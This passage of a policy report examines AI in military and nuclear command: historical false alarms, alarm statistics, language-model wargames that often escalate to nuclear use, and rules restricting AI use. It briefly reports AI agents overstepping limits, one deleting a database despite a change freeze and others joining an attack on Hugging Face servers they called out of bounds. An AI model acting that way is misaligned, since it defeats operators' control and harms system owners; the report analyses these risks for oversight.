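But the chatbot had an easy case because its user had described the facts. A drone that receives only coordinates and the label "naval facility" has no information that would lead it to refuse. It would have to detect on its own that the building is a school, and an enemy who learned how it decides could protect barracks by painting school signs on them. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, treats as open questions whether autonomous command systems could apply ethical principles reliably under stress or deliberate manipulation, and how anyone would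 verify that they do.

Machines would also refuse less independently than people. A hundred officers with different consciences are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but a hundred drones that run one model will probably all refuse or all obey, so a defect could leave a country undefended during a real attack. A commander may also find it hard to tell a unit that refuses from one that is out of control. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a design that reduces this difficulty by limiting the machine to four outcomes: act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. A human has to authorise anything that could cause irreversible harm. The machine can decline to act, but it has no authority to choose another action.

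Designing drones to refuse certain orders protects against a corrupt commander only as long as the commander can't change the design. A general would have to persuade hundreds of human officers to obey such an order, but might need only one software update to remove the refusal from every drone. To prevent this, someone outside the chain of command would have to approve changes to that part of the software. Commanders would probably resist this requirement even more than they resist needing a second signature on an order.

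## What is different about nuclear command?

The safeguards that Torges proposes for automated armies come from nuclear forces. In the United States, electronic locks also keep most nuclear warheads from arming without a code. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3, Hays (2026) describes the aim as an "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

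A warning of attack puts these two demands in conflict. Grid operators who doubt a reading can usually err on the safe side, for instance by cutting off some customers, but a president who doubts a warning has no obviously safe choice. If the president waits, the country could lose its land-based missiles, and launching could start a nuclear war by mistake. Experience doesn't help much, since no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack.

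### From sensor to order

The American chain of nuclear command is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere pick up the missiles minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. The warning must come from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one kind is not mistaken for an attack. Officers discuss the first signs in a threat assessment conference, a secure call between command posts. If the evidence grows stronger, they move to a missile attack conference that includes the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president chooses among prepared options and confirms the choice with identification codes. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short encrypted order to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers.

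Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles from nearby submarines. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. If officers need five minutes to assess the warning and five to assemble the conference, and crews need five to receive the order and launch, the president has ten minutes to decide. If the missile takes 12 minutes, those steps take longer than the flight. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

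| Step | What happens | Where AI stands in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars detect and track missiles | In use, in simple forms |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | In use for combining data; more under study, for example to recognise space debris and reflected sunlight |
| Conference | Commanders advise the president | Under discussion, for example to predict how an enemy would respond |
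| Decision | The president chooses | Ruled out by US policy, and several other nuclear states have made similar pledges |
| Order | Crews receive and carry out the order | Ruled out as a replacement for human action; proposed for rerouting messages around jamming |

Experts disagree about how much AI nuclear command systems already use. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and Mishra and Reiner trace automation and AI in nuclear systems back decades. Much of the disagreement is about what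 counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include programs that follow fixed rules, while Shanahan seems to mean newer systems that learn from data. Even so, his claim about intentions looks too strong, because Strategic Command told Congress in March 2025 that it saw opportunities to adopt machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture".

Shanahan worries more about systems outside NC3, with good reason. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more networks, sensors and intelligence tools feed into them. The president might not know that a chatbot had helped write an assessment, just as the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not. AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war without supplying any information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's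 conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though President Carter was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. The threat assessment conference was never escalated to a missile attack conference, the next level of alert. A training scenario had got into the computer that handled live warnings, and the Air Force later moved software testing to a separate site.

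Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip failed. NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. But other command posts had different numbers on their screens, and the sensors showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later, before engineers had identified the faulty chip.

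On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellites' view of the missile fields. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He had no second source to check against, since Soviet radars could not yet have seen any missiles. He distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, but he later admitted he had been only about half sure.

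Lin argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the 1979 scenario for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data a real attack would. That is right if the AI gets its data from the computer running the tape. But in 1979 the officers could check the sensors without going through that computer, and an AI with the same access could also have found that the sensors contradicted the tape. Its designers would have had to plan for that check in advance, whereas the officers could call a radar station when the warning came.

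AI might have helped more in 1983. Software trained to recognise sunlight on clouds could have discounted the false launches, and this is one of the uses now under study. But Soviet engineers learned about that particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite from the false alarm, so it would not have been in the data used to train an earlier system. Such a system might also have had no information about how a real war would begin. There are no real attacks to train on, so developers would have to rely on simulations like the one on the 1979 tape.

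People caught all three errors, which is some evidence against the fear that they will accept whatever a machine tells them. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because if officers had missed an error, there might be nobody left to record it. The record may therefore overstate how reliable people are.

### How believable is an alarm?

Even an excellent warning system gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the sensors detect it, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is then

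p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 10 million, and that the sensors detect almost every attack and give one false alarm in 100,000 days (about 274 years). In 10 million days we would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. This false alarm rate is generous to the sensors, since the United States had two serious false alarms within seven months.

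| Situation | Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 days | About 1% |
| Ordinary day, better sensors | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million days | About 9% |
| Crisis, original sensors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 days | About 99% |

Even if engineers cut false alarms tenfold, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. But if a crisis raised the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, 99 out of 100 alarms from the original sensors would be real. Leaders can therefore reasonably take the same signal more seriously in a crisis, provided that the crisis is real.

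Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm in 100,000 days, and a false intelligence report convinces leaders that the chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10 million. If the alarm sounds, they will think it is 99% likely to be real, when it is actually 99% likely to be false. Their confidence would be justified only if the system gave no more than one false alarm in a billion days. An AI that misreads diplomatic cables or a ship's cargo could therefore do more harm than better sensors could make up for, even if it isn't connected to any warning system.

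From 1981 the KGB asked its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, said that because Moscow wanted alarming reports, his colleagues sent them without believing them. The false satellite warning that Petrov received came during this operation. If staff asked a language model to find signs of an attack, it could produce alarming reports like these faster and make them more convincing.

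Hays rates the risk of using AI for various NC3 tasks, and rates automatic sorting of information in command centres as medium risk. The calculation suggests a higher rating, at least where the sorted information affects how likely leaders think an attack is.

Adding a second, independent kind of sensor helps far more than improving the first. If satellites and radars each give one false alarm in 100,000 days, independently, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 10 billion days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10 million, a double alarm is then about 99.9% likely to be real. But if 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other, a double false alarm comes about once in 10 million days, and the chance that the attack is real falls to about 50%. Running both streams of data through one AI model could easily create such a common cause,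 and so might weaken the rule that the sensors' evidence should be independent.

### Language models in wargames

Researchers have also studied whether language models would escalate a crisis by having them play national leaders. In early studies from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

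*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to match their choice. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made it.

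At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and players threatened strategic strikes in 76%. The only game without nuclear use seems to have been one in which GPT-5.2 played both sides and neither went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

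The effect of deadlines matters most for real command, because a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no time limit, and won six of eight when there was one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where the first use of nuclear weapons is 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Payne points out that each deadline came with its own scenario, so other differences between the scenarios could explain part of the change. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a time limit would have thought it timid.

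A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models directly for recommendations in 151 expert-written scenarios, including 76 about escalation, with real countries in the main role. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and every model chose nuclear use alone in less than 2%.

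These recommendations were unstable. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On many questions, the models must have had no strong favourite. The 43% alone doesn't show this, because a model that gives its favourite answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row in only about 44% of cases. But such a model would also give the same answer in at least four runs out of five on about 84% of questions, and the real figure was 67%. A staff officer who asks only once would not see this inconsistency. Setting a model to answer less randomly would make its answers more consistent but not better founded.

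The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the question did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. For example, a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often.

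Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power against an opponent with no nuclear weapons, in the last round of a game where launching guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93%. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. Five of the other models recommended launching in at least two thirds of runs in every language.

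Payne's study found nuclear use in 95% of games, while another study found it in under 2% of answers. Part of the gap arises because each game included many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include one. The rest of the gap must come from differences in design and models. Unlike a model advising on a single question, Payne's players had something to win, opponents who hit back, and in some scenarios a warning that the opportunity might not return.

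None of the experiments shows how a model would behave in a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and fixed victory conditions. Touchent presented the choice as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, but a model could treat such a game as fiction. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 19% of answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Their study also has no human answers for comparison.

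A real crisis could go better or worse than the games. It could go worse because a real opponent would try to deceive the system. The most useful finding for a military staff is probably how much the recommendations varied. If the time limit, the language or a single sentence can change them this much, whoever writes the prompt has a large and perhaps unnoticed influence on the advice.

### What AI could do for nuclear safety

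Lin thinks the public debate dwells too much on the dangers. Nobody seriously proposes to let a computer decide on a launch, and few people would object to software that completes words in a report on missile maintenance. Some uses between these extremes could make weapons safer. AI could predict which parts of a missile are about to fail, or help plan the flight path of a cruise missile months before anyone needs it. The US military must continuously evaluate the people it allows near nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, crime or drug use, and software could flag cases for a human to review. Software could also verify people's identity at the door by the way they walk.

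Lin offers tests for telling safer uses from riskier ones. A use is less risky if:

- mistakes have small consequences;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear right answer to compare it with;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- an independent safeguard can limit the damage when it fails.

Predictive maintenance passes nearly all of these tests. Combining early-warning data, which Lin also lists as possibly helpful, does badly on the first and third, and for the fourth there are records of false alarms but not of real attacks. That doesn't rule it out, but its safety would depend almost entirely on the last two tests, that is, on whether officers could still read the sensors without it.

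The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time. Hays suggests that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more people. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, based on interviews with 32 experts for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists greater confidence in warnings among the main opportunities. If officers in the earlier example could assess a warning in two minutes instead of five, the president would have 13 minutes instead of ten.

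That depends on who gets the three minutes, since a command that values speed could use them to launch sooner. At a meeting of more than 60 specialists, one panellist argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slow (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The designers of the locks on American warheads apparently also valued delay, since Hays reports that they deliberately built it in to allow for human oversight.

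The value of those minutes also depends on a country's forces. Silo missiles are vulnerable to a first strike, so there is pressure to launch them on warning. Submarines at sea can survive an attack, so a country that relies on them can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Lin notes that giving up silo missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings, whatever software processes them, but takes no position on whether to do so. The United States keeps its plans for responding to a warning deliberately ambiguous. Lin and Shanahan both warn that AI could make waiting harder if it helps an enemy find submarines. Leaders who fear losing their last secure weapons have less reason to wait for confirmation.

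### A ceiling on the chance of accidental launch

If some uses of AI reduce the risk of accidental launch and others increase it, governments need a way to estimate their combined effect. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear states agree to keep the probability of accidental launch below a set limit, for example 1 in 10 million per year. Each country could meet the limit in its own way, with or without AI.

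The idea of setting targets for results comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first listed the safety equipment a reactor must have, and later added targets, such as a 1986 benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate that probability with event trees, which start from a fault and follow each way it could develop. Such a target can still apply after the technology changes, which matters for AI because a list of required safeguards could be out of date within a year.

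Saltini and Pan sketch a tree that starts with an AI inventing a threat. Putting invented numbers on it shows how the method works:

- the AI invents a convincing threat once in ten years (0.1 a year);
- other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100;
- operators fail to check the original sensor data 1 time in 20;
- leaders launch on the false warning 1 time in 100.

The result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2 million per year. This one fault would produce five times the risk that the ceiling allows for all faults combined, so the country would have to remove the AI from that task or strengthen a safeguard. A full assessment would add up the results of the trees for every possible starting fault.

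The last factor is the weakest part of the estimate. Suppose that operators are most likely to skip their check in a severe crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and would launch on a false warning half the time. The total becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 40,000, which is 50 times higher. Nobody can measure how often leaders would launch on a false warning, because no president has ever had to make that choice, and exercises are a poor substitute because the participants know the missiles aren't real.

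Past experience also can't show that an accidental nuclear launch is sufficiently unlikely. When something has not happened in n years, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its yearly probability is below about 3/n. Some 80 years without an accidental launch therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 1 in 27. Showing in this way that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

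Nuclear power has far better data than nuclear command. Engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times, and the world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Two accidents with large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, make the rate about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the American benchmark. Neither plant was under American rules, so this does not prove that American estimates are wrong, but it is a reason to distrust very small calculated probabilities, even when the data are good.

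Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this, including that such methods handle human error and the habits of organisations poorly. They would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation shows. They also accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable figure too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

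Comparisons would be easier to defend than the ceiling. In the example, an AI that invented threats half as often would halve the risk whether leaders launched 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 2, so an engineer could recommend it without knowing which was true. This holds only if the change doesn't affect the other factors. A more reliable AI may lead operators to check the sensor data less often, and if they failed to check 1 time in 5 instead of 1 time in 20, the total risk would double. The armed forces could measure that failure rate, unlike the probability that a president would launch, by feeding false warnings into exercises without telling the operators beforehand. They would have to keep those warnings out of the live system, because exercise data that entered it in November 1979 caused a false alarm.

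## How far can restrictions on use prevent these failures?

Saltini and Pan would let each nuclear state choose how to stay under a limit on accidents. Governments have mostly preferred use-based restrictions, which are rules about the purposes or settings in which people may use AI. Such a rule might keep language models out of a missile-warning centre, or allow them there only if an officer checks their output. Companies could still build the same models and sell them for other purposes.

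### Pledges, laws and directives

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Chinese version, which Lin quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds the words "instead of AI". The statement is not binding, and it covers only the decision itself. AI could still process the warning data and draft the advice that a president uses to make the decision.

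US law is more specific but not much stricter. The 2025 defence act, reproduced in part in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. Congress named three safeguards: the way the weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. The section contains no penalty, and "should not" is weaker than "shall not". Congress also welcomed the use of AI in early-warning networks in the same section.

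The main American policy on conventional weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, which suits a military with many kinds of weapons but makes a violation hard to prove. The directive also applies only to weapon systems. A chatbot that helps an analyst write an intelligence report is not a weapon, so the directive did not apply to the report about the Chinese ship.

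Until June 2026 the United States had a broader rule for nuclear decisions. Guidance under Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 forbade agencies to use AI in ways that took people out of the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. President Trump rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The published text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex that might mention them. Strategic Command's 2025 promise also used the phrase "informing and executing", but a promise by one command is easier to drop than a presidential order. Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but it does not seem to have published the new version.

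The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these rules into law. The bill it approved in June would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would also define human judgment over other weapons. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a system down, enough data to supervise it, and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting as well. The bill had not been taken up by the full Senate by mid-November, and will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress first passes a compromise with the House version (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) follows the negotiations).

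The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law that regulates civilian AI by use. It bans a few uses and lists others as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI that its maker intends as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, build in automatic logging and design for human oversight, which includes helping operators stay aware of automation bias. A model that only forecasts demand would probably not count as a safety component. In finance, the list covers AI that scores individuals' credit or prices life and health insurance, but not trading programs. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

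The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

International rules on autonomous weapons are at an even earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting them, but this decision does not yet restrict anyone. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules.

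### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

A company can also restrict use through its contracts. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, arguing that a supplier's policy should not limit lawful uses. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude in military contracts.

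Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the government makes military decisions, but argues that a company can set a few broad limits in advance without judging individual operations. The Pentagon argues that officers cannot plan a mission around a supplier that might object halfway through, and that voters did not elect Anthropic. Fudan University's analysis finds merit in both arguments and recommends tiered rules that neither the company nor the military could change alone, with review beforehand and logs to examine afterwards.

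In August a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

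Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. Trump then made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although waivers of up to a year are possible. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and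 Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects these principles to become standard contract requirements.

The clause about suppliers could prevent some malfunctions and prolong others. It protects the military against an unannounced update that changes how a tool behaves. But a supplier may be the first to learn of a defect, because it sees the same model fail for other customers. If the supplier needs approval to repair the model or switch it off, the model stays in use until someone in the government hears about the defect, believes the report and acts on it.

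Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, they would have done little to prevent the failures in Iran. Maven used Claude to propose and rank targets that people then approved, and a rule against fully autonomous weapons permits that.

### The case for regulating use

In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked US senators for what she called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes the same case by comparing AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody can judge how dangerous it is without knowing which.

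Restricting where a model is used can greatly reduce expected losses, even if the model itself doesn't improve. Suppose a company uses one model in 100 places, and the model fails once a year in each. In 95 of the places a failure costs $1,000, and in the other five it costs $10 million. The expected loss is about $50.1 million a year. If the company keeps the model out of those five places, the expected loss falls to $95,000.

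The company also doesn't need to understand the model to do this. Researchers do not yet know which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues focus their advice on what people can decide without that knowledge. The first step is to judge whether a proposed setting, such as critical infrastructure or the armed forces, is high-stakes and how a failure there could spread.

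Rules about use can be precise enough for an outsider to check compliance. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires human review and approval of any AI-generated change to the safety-critical or security-critical parts of its software. Developers must treat code from an AI as "unverified input" and keep a record of the models and versions that produced it. They may not put non-public information into AI tools the department has not approved, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. An auditor can look up whether a reviewer approved a change, but cannot check a model's safety in the same way.

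Restrictions on use also leave useful models available. According to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the advocacy group Encode, which helped write Section 1638, the law lets the armed forces use AI for early warning and communications while people keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asks for similar limits on other military uses in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Neither group wants to ban military AI, which probably helps explain why Republican senators accepted much of the Democrats' text in the committee bill.

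This case for restricting use is strong, and critics who dismiss use rules as paperwork tend to overlook the calculation behind it. But the calculation assumes that the 95 harmless places are separate from the five dangerous ones, that people keep the model where the rule allows it, and that the rule stays in force.

### A rule binds people, not a faulty model

A utility can obey every rule in force and still receive a wrong answer from a permitted system. If European law classed the imagined switching assistant as high-risk, its maker would have to test it, log its output and design it for human oversight. Even then, the assistant could work from an outdated diagram. These duties make errors less likely and easier to trace, but they do not guarantee that the model will follow its instructions.

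Telling a model about a rule on use doesn't ensure that it will obey, either. Lemkin's freeze on changes was such a rule, and the agent deleted his database anyway. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds and then joined it. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them towards a task.

The objection is much weaker against an outright ban than against a list of conditions. If a grid company uses no model to rank its most important alarms, a model malfunction cannot hide one. A ban removes the model from the place where its errors would matter, so it works regardless of how the model behaves. A conditional rule leaves the model there, so its protection depends on people meeting the conditions.

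The Pentagon does not always follow its own restrictions on AI. Its six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021, call for testing and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten AI projects. Officials on four of them said the project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in service. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also only a memo that nobody has to follow, so the GAO's findings are weaker evidence against restrictions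 that Congress might write into law.

### Permitted uses feed forbidden decisions

Lin describes a nuclear chain of command in which software processes the data from satellites and radars, judges whether an attack is under way and presents a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no other person involved. This would comply with Biden and Xi's promise, because a human makes the decision. But the leader would know only what the software had reported about the attack. Lin adds that it is unclear whether promises to keep a human "in the loop" cover the assessment of early warnings or only the final choice.

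In the company with 100 places, suppose that one in 100 of the cheap failures misleads someone who is making one of the expensive decisions. Even if everyone follows the rule, the 95 permitted places then cause an expected 0.95 expensive failures a year, which cost $9.5 million. Keeping the model out of the five dangerous places still removes most of the loss, but the remaining loss is about $9.6 million, roughly a hundred times the $95,000 that the company expected.

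One answer is to extend the rule to actions that inform a decision, as the Biden guidance did. Governments have found this position hard to maintain. Shanahan points out that the US State Department's first draft of a declaration on responsible military AI promised human involvement in all actions critical to informing nuclear decisions, and that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The extended rule is also hard to apply. Weather forecasts, intelligence summaries and the software that sorts a commander's messages all inform decisions, so a rule that covered every influence would forbid many routine tools. Gillibrand's proposal on targeting is easier to apply because it names a specific task.

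Shanahan suggests a rule that would avoid drawing this line. Staff would have to disclose any use of generative AI (software that produces text or images) in an assessment that supports the choice of a nuclear option. Disclosure wouldn't prevent errors, but it would give readers a reason to look for them. In the case of the Chinese ship, a label could have prompted the check that someone made only when aircraft were already in the air. Readers stop noticing labels that appear on everything, so labels would work better if they marked the particular claim that came from the AI, such as the identification of the cargo.

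### General-purpose tools drift into other work

Restrictions on use are simplest when a tool has only one use. The Harpy drone attacks radars, so a government can restrict it by deciding where it may fly. Use is harder to restrict on GenAI.mil, where each user decides, many times a day, what the tool is for. Users there had set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents within five months, according to Fudan University's analysis.

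Even rare lapses add up at that scale. If one in 1,000 of the site's 1.5 million users gave it an unsuitable task each week, that would be about 78,000 a year. If supervisors caught 99% of them, 780 would still get through. These rates are invented, but the report on the Chinese ship shows that a single case can be dangerous.

Officials can write rules based on the role that an AI's output plays in a decision. The US Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight of "high impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, for instance on critical infrastructure. Such a rule works only if someone notices that an output has taken on this role. The analyst who asked a chatbot about a manifest was not deciding anything, and the officers who made the decision relied on an intelligence report that, as far as they knew, was an analyst's work.

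A ban on unapproved tools can make drift harder to see, because staff who use a public chatbot against company policy have a reason not to mention it.

The Pentagon's software instruction suggests a better point at which to apply a rule. It applies when code is about to enter the shared code base, a step every change has to go through whatever produced it, rather than each time a programmer questions a model. Intelligence services could do the same with reports. They could treat any AI-generated claim as unverified until an analyst had traced it to its source, and apply that rule when the report went out. The rule would then not depend on how the analyst had classified the original question. It would take time, and it would fail if the analyst hid the use of a chatbot, but it would have covered the report on the ship, which Directive 3000.09 did not.

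### Agents reach systems where nobody put them

Rules on use assume that someone chooses where a system operates. The EU Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use for which the maker designed them, but nobody intended OpenAI's agents to operate on Hugging Face's servers. If such an agent had got into a European power company, the high-risk list would not have covered it, because the company had not deployed it and its maker had not designed it for electricity supply. The Act's exclusion for research and testing before a product goes on the market would probably have applied to the exercise as well.

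The owner of a system cannot prevent this kind of intrusion by restricting its own use of AI. A utility may ban AI agents from its control network, but the ban does not stop an agent that gets in from a laboratory's test. The utility has to rely on passwords, firewalls and staff who watch for intruders, as it does against human hackers.

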